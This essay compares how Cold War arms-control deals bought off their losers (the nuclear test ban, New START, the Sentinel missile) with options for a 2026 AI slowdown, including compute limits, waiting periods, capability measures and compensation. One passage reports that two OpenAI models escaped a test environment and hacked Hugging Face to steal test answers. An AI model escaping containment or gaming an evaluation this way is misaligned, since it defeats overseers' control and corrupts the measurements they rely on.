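The American nuclear laboratories had much more to lose. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the warheads, Sandia engineered the other parts, and all three organised much of their work around test explosions in Nevada. In 1992 Congress suspended testing for nine months. It allowed up to 15 more tests for specific safety and reliability problems and required testing to end in September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then.

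In the spring of 1993, officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests, six for each design laboratory and three for Britain. She called a meeting and invited outside experts, including Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed testing. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, von Hippel (2019) describes how he and a retired Livermore scientist questioned the technical case for the tests. When it was clear that O'Leary was not convinced, he recalls, Sandia's director said the laboratories could accept her view if they got "as much funding for not testing" as they had been getting for testing.

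President Clinton sided with O'Leary in July, although the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. The laboratories' leaders then worked with Victor Reis, an official who soon took charge of the weapons programme, to design what became Stockpile Stewardship. Scientists would look after the existing warheads using computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

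The three laboratory directors had each specified the investments they would need to support a test ban, and each laboratory got a major new project and a supercomputer. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, put the planned cost of stockpile stewardship at $4–5 billion a year for ten years, about the same as the testing programme, and acknowledge that there would be no peace dividend. Von Hippel, who joined the White House staff that autumn, found a colleague there making sure that the budget office gave the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year.

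Livermore gained the most. Some officials thought the country no longer needed two design laboratories, but Livermore received a giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, which cost $3.5 billion. It also took on the job of checking Los Alamos's work. O'Leary said in 1995 that the Pentagon was uncomfortable without an independent review, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. That August, Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosions. He later said he could do so because the laboratories' directors had assured him the programme would work (Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

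Critics Mello, Lichterman and Weida (1999) argued in *Stockpile Stewardship Charade* that the government had bought the laboratories' acquiescence behind closed doors and paid too much, since simply remaking old parts would have cost much less. They also expected that the laboratories would have undermined the treaty without the money. But von Hippel's account suggests that the laboratories were in a weak position in 1993, when the president and large majorities in both houses of Congress favoured a ban. Clinton might have stopped the tests for less money then. He needed the laboratory directors' support far more after Republicans won Congress in 1994, and by then he already had it.

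### Why the Senate still rejected the treaty

The Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999. It needed 67 votes to pass and received 48, with 51 against.

The directors had endorsed the treaty in early 1998, but their support was cautious. Livermore's director, Bruce Tarter, told senators a week before the vote that a well-funded programme had "an excellent chance" of maintaining the weapons without tests. But he also said it was "not a sure thing" and that every year the laboratories had received less than they requested (Tarter (1999), in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*). Any honest scientist might have said the same of an unfinished programme, but a director who wanted more money also had little reason to sound completely confident.

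In *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kimball (2009) attributes the treaty's defeat mainly to party politics and a weak White House campaign. By mid-September, opponents had persuaded 34 senators, enough to block the treaty. Republican leaders then offered a vote at short notice, and Democrats accepted. Kimball directs a group that supported the treaty, but Republican senators also complained that they had too little time. Opponents had substantive objections too, including doubts that the United States could detect cheating.

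The payment to the laboratories did not depend on the treaty. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico, home of Los Alamos and Sandia, voted against the ban. His state was already getting the money and had no obvious reason to expect to lose it if the Senate rejected the treaty. Making the money conditional on approval would have given him a reason to vote yes, but Clinton needed the laboratories' support years before the vote.

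John F. Kennedy had handled a similar problem better in 1963, when he wanted the Senate to approve a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs set four conditions, called safeguards, including an "aggressive" programme of underground tests and continued support for the laboratories. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, Kennedy promised to meet the conditions, and the treaty passed 80 to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* explains that this kind of bargaining can change votes that debate does not. Clinton offered six safeguards, but the hurried schedule in 1999 left senators no time to negotiate over them. The drawback of Kennedy's bargain was that the United States carried out hundreds more tests underground.

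The limit on testing has held anyway. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and the laboratories have kept their political influence since, so this case meets both criteria. In October 2025 Trump called for testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear whether he meant explosions. No explosive test had followed by December 2026. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

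Funding for Stockpile Stewardship also lasted, although Air & Space Forces Magazine had predicted in 2000 that support would fade after the Senate's vote. Von Hippel found that by 2019 the government was spending more on the weapons programme, after inflation, than during the Cold War. It had about 80% fewer operational warheads, so it was spending at least five times as much on each one. He thinks poor management also contributed to the increase. The bargain ended test explosions, but it did not shrink the laboratories, and their scientists preserved many of the skills needed to start testing again.

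### New START and the Sentinel missile

In April 2010 Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Obama's party had 58 Senate seats when the treaty came to a vote, so he needed at least nine Republican votes to ratify it.

Jon Kyl, who had organised much of the opposition to the test ban, led the bargaining for the Republicans. Obama promised $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear laboratories and factories, and raised the offer to about $85 billion in November. The Senate also required him to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three parts of the nuclear force: land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. It approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26.

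Kyl voted no, but 13 Republicans voted yes. They included both senators from Tennessee, where the government planned to spend several billion dollars replacing an old uranium plant. Both senators from Wyoming, which has a missile base, voted no. The money may have won a few votes, but it did not win over the senators from every state that benefited.

In 2012 the administration postponed a new plutonium building it had promised Los Alamos. The senators who had voted for the treaty could not take back their votes. When a side payment comes after the vote, its recipients depend on later budgets, so they may ask for more in advance next time.

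The United States could comply with the treaty without closing any missile bases. Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for a study of closing missile silos, much as it had once barred a study of closing Mather Air Force Base. In 2014 the Pentagon decided to reduce its deployed land-based missiles to 400 but keep all 450 silos, with 50 of them empty and ready for use.

The modernisation promise also helped to start the Sentinel, a missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III. The project involves replacing more than 600 facilities across five states (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). By 2024 its estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion. American law requires the Pentagon to end a programme after an overrun that large unless it certifies that the weapon is essential and has no cheaper alternative.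 The Pentagon certified the Sentinel but revoked its approval for full development. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported that officials expected to decide on that approval again by the end of 2026.

Meanwhile, Northrop began building a new plant in Utah in July (Singsit (2026), *New Northrop Grumman facility to boost USAF Sentinel ICBM programme*), and the company and the Air Force are preparing for flight tests in 2027. Wolfe (2026) reported on 5 December that renewed approval was close (*As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). Shortly before the decision, the Air Force still had no new cost figures ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. This fits the pattern Spinney described, in which a programme gathers supporters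 before anyone knows its price.

New START was only one reason for the Sentinel. The Air Force first deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and would have wanted a replacement eventually. But the bargain gave the Sentinel's supporters a written presidential commitment to quote, and the programme has continued since the treaty ended.

### What followed New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after 15 years. The United States and Russia could extend it only once and had done so in 2021. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia formally barred them in August 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same.

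Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When those six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (Kommersant, 2026) reported that Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

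On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable. China has less reason to accept a limit because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up, which he called "a hard thing to do for me". American officials have discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

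The United States and Russia could each add deployed warheads fairly quickly, because New START limited the warheads on missiles and bombers but did not require either country to destroy those in storage. In July a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, said the Americans had confirmed they were ready to use this reserve (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). He was blaming Washington for the treaty's end, so his account needs confirmation.

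Arms companies probably did not end New START, since they could build the Sentinel missile and new submarines within its limits. The war in Ukraine and the dispute over including China are better explanations. The companies would have more reason to fight a treaty with much lower limits, because the Pentagon might then need far fewer Sentinels, or none.

### Whether governments wanted the weapons they gave up

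Sceptics of arms control argue that limits survive only on weapons nobody wanted. Chemical weapons, nuclear artillery and the germ warfare programme that Richard Nixon ended all fit this argument well.

The other cases fit it less well. In 1921 the Americans were paying for 15 large warships, although Congress was losing enthusiasm. NATO governments had withstood huge protests to deploy the missiles that the INF Treaty later banned. The nuclear laboratories asked for every test the law allowed. All three limits lasted well over ten years.

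In each of these cases, however, those affected could still do similar work. Shipbuilders could make cruisers and carriers, missile makers could make ship-launched versions, and weapons scientists could simulate explosions. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a limit would survive if it left a powerful industry with nothing similar to do. Governments also sign only agreements whose limits they are willing to accept, so existing agreements cannot show how an industry would respond to one that its government disliked.

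A government can also change its mind about which weapons it wants. In 1991 the U.S. Navy saw little need for nuclear cruise missiles on its ships, but by the 2020s Congress was insisting on them.

### Designs for dealing with the losers

Most of these designs lasted long enough to count as survival, but they differ in what they left behind.

| Design | Example | How long the limit held | What the losers kept or gained | Main weakness |
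|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare work that is nearly finished | Washington Naval Treaty | Almost 15 years | Two battleships and two carriers to complete | Building moved to cruisers |
| Ban one version and allow a similar one | INF Treaty | 31 years | Continued production of missiles for ships | Production could quickly serve the banned use again |
| Exchange promises without a treaty | Withdrawals of 1991 | 35 years so far for the US Army | Nothing, but few objected | No inspections, and later leaders can reverse it |
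| Restrict trade with countries that stay out | Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 years so far | Access to civilian export markets | Needs firms with large civilian sales |
| Pay firms to destroy the weapons | US chemical weapons programme | Work ended in 2023 | New contracts for a fixed task | Contractors can gain from delay |
| Pay for substitute work | Stockpile Stewardship | 34 years so far | Budgets, staff and new equipment | Preserves the ability to restart and does not guarantee votes |
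| Promise modernisation in return for votes | New START | 15 years | New missiles, submarines and bombers | The new programmes can outlast the limit |

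## Designing an AI slowdown that its losers would not block

Many of the people who called for slower AI in 2026 worked for the companies that would have to slow down. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, in case AI systems began to design their successors faster than anyone could understand. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

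A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The incident alarmed the signatories, but they also wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Olson would have expected a group of firms this small to reach a bargain among themselves. But antitrust law makes such a bargain risky, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

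### Limits on compute, models and speed

A government could limit the inputs, mainly compute, that companies use to build better models. It could also require a model to pass safety tests before work continues, or cap how much progress is allowed in a given period. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) suggests that a lasting policy would combine all three in sequence.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limits on how companies use their compute. At least 70% would go to running models for outside customers, and at least 25% to safety research, with the code and results made public. If both are shares of total compute, at most 5% would be left for everything else, including secret work on better models. In an emergency the government could raise the customers' share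 to 100%, which would stop progress while leaving all the chips running.

In the long run, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors. Its example is a rule that a company must keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. A company just under that ceiling would still have about an 11% chance of causing one over a year. The group accepts that such risk estimates are subjective.

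The group's larger proposal, Plan A, begins with an international agreement and adds strict domestic rules later, though the group now thinks it may be better to start domestically. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a stricter draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed several years ago. The coalition would also move all but small clusters of AI chips to monitored sites and ban some research. People could keep using existing models.

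In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to make models safer.

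*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would add risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

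OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

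The White House secured its own agreement with the companies, but it contains no limits. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a company could follow it while doubling its compute every year. It does give outsiders a reason to be inside the companies, where any real limit would need them.

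### Measuring capability

A limit on capability needs a number that rivals accept. A week before OpenAI's essay, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage of *n* words and records the probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, that the model assigned to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). If the probabilities for a two-word passage are 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

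Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

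The Washington Naval Treaty had a similar flaw. It limited battleships, so navies built more cruisers. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and has reason to distrust a measure OpenAI chose, but his objection would be valid from anyone. A set of secret tests on many kinds of task would be harder to game, but companies would probably argue for years about what to include.

### How much time the measures would gain

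Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks this forecast is slightly too low. The gain is small because the company delays one large training run but continues its other research.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay may erase much of one company's lead but barely change when the industry as a whole reaches a given level.

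Waiting periods do better in the same forecasts. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the forecasters want a much longer slowdown, which gives them some reason to find small steps inadequate.

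Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes the United States would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

### The response in Washington

Trump rejected both a slowdown and an agreement. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fear of AI to other "hoaxes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later, hours before the accord, he said that governing AI together with Xi Jinping would hurt American companies. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium, arguing that "we'll lose the race to China".

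Yet the administration had just agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so Trump was mainly refusing shared rules, not all contact.

Other politicians were more willing. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Gold thought Trump's position stood out even beside Xi's (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). In a September poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development (*Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, Reuters, via KSL). But Senate talks on a bill had stalled, and Garekar judged major legislation unlikely before a serious incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

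Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Sacks's reading prevails, the accord could make a binding limit harder to pass, because opponents can say that the companies already police themselves.

### Who would lose

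The losers depend heavily on what a government decides to limit.

| Target | Who loses first | Rough size of the loss | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Frontier developers and their researchers | Sales of better models that never appear | Customers, if more computing goes to existing models |
| Capability | The developer in the lead | A lead of a few months | Developers close behind |
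| New chips | Nvidia, its suppliers, builders and utilities | Up to $180 billion a year of orders, for a cut of a quarter | Owners of existing chips |
| Existing data centres | Owners, lenders and counties that tax them | About $9 billion a year for each idle gigawatt | Neighbours who object to them |

The figure for new chips is a quarter of the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest in 2026. It is an upper estimate because some of that spending is not on AI. A limit on new chips could also divide the industry. If no one could add capacity, the hyperscalers could charge more for theirs, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their capacity, would pay more. Owners of taxi licences have long defended limits on new ones because they too gain from scarcity.

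A cap on AI capabilities costs the leader most. Anthropic had annualized sales of $68 billion in late 2026. If a cap let rivals match its models and take a tenth of those sales, Anthropic would lose about $7 billion a year, and the rivals would have reason to support the cap. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Leicht notes that cynics think this would benefit Meta, which they consider better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

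A slowdown would hurt shareholders by lowering the value of AI companies, even if every data centre stayed full. In September, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, much of which depends on models it has not built yet. A limit that reduced that valuation by 10% would cost its investors $140 billion. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, so many ordinary savers would share in such losses.

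Investors may fear a mild slowdown less than these sums suggest. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the reaction to a six-week delay doesn't show how investors would react to one lasting six years.

### The cost of idling a gigawatt

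A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion to build, according to TechDefused, a technology site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that it costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The calculation below assumes a total of $50 billion, with $35 billion paying for chips and servers that last six years, as Google assumes its servers do. The other $15 billion pays for buildings, power and cooling, which might last twenty years.

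The owner has to recover the price and pay lenders and shareholders a return, here 8% a year. The equal yearly payment on a sum *P* over *n* years at rate *r* is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). This gives $7.6 billion a year for the chips and servers and $1.5 billion for the rest, or $9.1 billion in total. If the chips lasted only four years, the total would be $12.1 billion.

An owner that idles the chips still owes this money and saves only the running costs. Carpinelli and colleagues put those at about $0.2 million a year for a rack that costs $4.5 million to install. At that ratio, $50 billion of equipment costs $2.2 billion a year to run.

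Now suppose the owner uses the chips to serve existing models. At the lowest rent Carpinelli and colleagues found, $6.6 million a rack, the site would earn $73 billion a year if it were always in use. Big customers pay much less, and no site is always full, so the table uses an income of $15 billion, about a fifth of the quoted rent. The last row uses half that income.

| Use of one gigawatt | Income | Running cost | Capital cost | Owner's result |
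|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | $9.1 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Serving existing models | $15 billion | $2.2 billion | $9.1 billion | +$3.7 billion |
| Serving existing models after rents halve | $7.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $9.1 billion | −$3.8 billion |

Rents might well fall if every developer switched at once. A company that used half its compute for research would have to move a fifth of its total compute to serving customers to meet a 70% minimum, which would raise the amount serving customers by 40%. Customers would also pay less for models that no longer improved. Even in the bad case, though, switching the chips to running existing models removes more than half of the owner's loss.

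Who pays depends on the contract. If a developer has promised to pay for capacity even when it sits idle, the developer bears the loss and the cloud company and its lenders are safe. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Idling that much would cost around $17 billion a year at these prices, although some of its older sites cost less to build.

These figures also help explain why Anthropic could afford its delay. Leaving one gigawatt idle for six weeks would cost about $1 billion, but Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so much of its computing could stay in use. That continued research is also why the forecasters found that the delay gained so little time.

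### A commission for compute

Congress could ask a commission to set a ceiling on research compute for each large developer, with all the ceilings taking effect unless Congress rejected them as a package. Industry now has the advantage of only needing to block a law, but under this arrangement it would need a majority in Congress to stop the ceilings. Opponents of military base closures faced the same requirement under the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) process.

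The incentives in Congress would be different, though. Each BRAC list left most members with nothing to lose. A list of compute ceilings would name perhaps six companies, including all the ones that matter. Those companies could campaign against it together, and each already lobbies every member of Congress.

An AI slowdown lacks BRAC's other conditions. The Pentagon wanted to close its surplus bases, but no AI company thinks it has surplus chips. There is also no accepted way to decide how much research compute is too much. A president would also have to send the list to Congress, which Trump would be unlikely to do.

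Congress approved the procedure for closing military bases (BRAC) before anyone knew which bases would close, and the same order could work well for AI. Frontier developers overtake one another every few months, so none can be sure of leading when a future cap takes effect. They may find it easier to accept a rule now than after one of them has pulled ahead. The veterans' hospital commission failed after officials published its targets too early, so a law for AI should settle the procedure before setting any company's cap.

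### Paying the losers

Cash compensation would be very expensive. The most generous side payment in the Cold War cases went to the nuclear laboratories, which received $4–5 billion a year from the government in the 1990s. That is about $9 billion in today's prices, roughly enough to compensate owners for idling one gigawatt of AI computing capacity. Owners would probably sue for more, because AI chips are private property, unlike the military bases closed under the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) process. If the government paid in full, companies might build more capacity in the hope of being compensated for it.

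Letting companies keep serving existing models is a better side payment, since customers provide the money. The treaty that banned ground-launched missiles likewise let General Dynamics go on making a similar one for ships. Both arrangements share a weakness, which is that they preserve the means to resume the banned activity. Companies could switch their chips back to training within days.

The plan would need a separate provision for researchers, since they would lose interesting work even if the chips stayed in use. The government could buy safety research from the companies, much as it replaced nuclear tests with simulations at the weapons laboratories. Renting a quarter of a gigawatt of computing capacity for this research would cost about $2.8 billion a year if the owners charged only what it cost them. The scientists would keep their teams and some of their skills, and a few might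 prefer the new work. They would also stay ready to resume their old work, as the weapons laboratories stayed ready to resume testing.

### Paying people to check

Inspectors can become a political constituency for keeping a limit on AI, because their jobs depend on it. Amodei's embedded evaluators, the accord's outside auditors and the treaty's chip monitors would all be paid to check compliance. If 1,000 evaluators cost $300,000 a year each, the inspection industry would take in $300 million a year. That could support a trade association, but it would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

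American engineering firms supported the Nunn-Lugar programme for a similar reason, but they had a fixed stock of missiles to destroy. Evaluators would have work for as long as companies built new models, so they might resist ending a limit that was no longer useful. They might also avoid shutting down the development they monitor.

Who hires the auditors matters more than how much they charge. An auditor that a company can dismiss has reason to overlook problems. A government agency could choose the auditors and collect their fees from all developers, so no company could reward a favourable report. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, and no agency exists to choose them instead.

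### Matching a rival's steps

Rivals can make reciprocal promises without a treaty, as George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1991. Anthropic has tried this with its competitors by slowing one training run and adopting a waiting period. OpenAI has its own proposal, but a shared rule would require both companies to accept the same measure, and they disagree about perplexity as a measure.

A country that slows its AI development first may give up less than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy American models and could steal the methods behind them. The United States could therefore slow down first and lose only part of its lead. If China then caught up anyway, the United States would know that China did not intend to stop, and could speed up again.

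But the promises of 1991 concerned weapons that few officers wanted to keep, and the two presidents trusted each other enough to do without inspectors. Trump says he does not want to cooperate on AI while America is ahead. Even Amodei would combine talks with continued limits on China's access to chips, which Beijing is likely to see as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Reciprocity also requires each government to see when the other has matched its step, and satellite photographs would not show a switch from training models to serving customers.

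### Keeping new interests small

Compensation costs less if fewer people depend on the race. States could start by putting expiry dates on their tax breaks for data centres, so that companies would have to win a vote to keep them, rather than opponents having to win one to end them. The best expiry date would be when the servers wear out, because the owner already has to decide then whether to replace them.

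Expiry dates are easy to extend. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres was due to end in 2035, but in 2023 the state offered to extend it to 2040 or 2050 for the largest investors. The more a company invested, the longer it could keep the exemption. A state that wants to remain able to end a tax break should do the opposite. A strict law might shrink the benefit each year, so that companies would have less to defend when it ended.

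Termination clauses can do the same for contracts. The American government can usually cancel its own orders "for convenience", paying for work already done but not the profit a supplier had hoped to earn. AI developers and cloud companies could agree in advance who pays if a law limits training. Lenders would then charge for that risk at the start, and some projects would not go ahead. Without such a clause, a developer that owes ten years of rent has a strong reason to fight any limit that leaves it unable to pay.

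Utilities need different terms. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserved, for up to twelve years. The rule protects households from paying for unused power lines, so they have less reason to want a data centre kept open. But it also makes idling a data centre more expensive for its owner. A state could reduce that cost by letting the owner transfer its connection to a factory or other user.

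The government can also avoid political engineering in its own AI spending. Military AI work and public data centres would gain defenders whether officials spread them over many districts or put them all in one town. Small competitive grants, like those of the Technology Reinvestment Project, would be safer. That project lacked defenders, which was a weakness in a programme meant to help workers but would be useful in one that a government might need to stop.

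Public guarantees for AI debt would do the most damage. In 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee $250 million of loans to Lockheed, which was close to bankruptcy. The measure passed the Senate by a single vote. Lockheed repaid the loans, but until it did, the government would have lost money by letting the company fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI investment. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said the company did not want government guarantees.

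If the government guaranteed half of the $30 billion borrowed to build a one-gigawatt data center, a limit on AI that bankrupted the owner could cost taxpayers up to $15 billion. The finance ministry would then have the same reason as the lenders to oppose the limit. A promise not to rescue AI companies is hard to believe once their debts threaten banks and insurers, so regulators would have to cap those institutions' lending to AI companies well before a crisis.

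### Limits that suit the companies proposing them

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that hold back their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and argues that his company should not set the pace. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar complaint from the right. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Risk assessments and resident evaluators also cost small companies a larger share of their income than they cost big ones.

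Some of Amodei's requests are hard to explain this way. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape lawsuits by complying with safety rules. Most industries ask for the reverse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both requests but thinks Anthropic's idea of good safety practice is still far too weak.

The only limits that get adopted may be ones that suit some companies. American chemical makers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention because it protected their exports, and the ban still stopped the weapons. A fair test of a rule is whether it would change what its sponsor does. The White House accord mostly fails that test, but a 60-day wait would pass because Anthropic and OpenAI both use their newest models to build the next ones. Legislators could also ask each developer to comment on its rivals'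 proposals, as Kaplan did with perplexity, because competitors know where the loopholes are.

### The benefits that a slowdown would delay

A slowdown could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Suppose that better AI would eventually save a million lives a year. A two-month delay would then lead to about 167,000 more deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would still save lives on average as long as it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 48,000.

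This sum favours delay only if delay reduces the danger. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Leicht warns that a country could halt AI development and later resume it in a worse position. Chips would keep improving during a halt, for example, so progress might be faster and harder to control when it restarted.

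The objection is weakest against rules that move compute from research to existing models. Doctors and scientists could still use today's AI, probably at lower prices, and would only have to wait longer for improvements. The objection is much stronger against shutting down data centres, which would take away tools that people already rely on.
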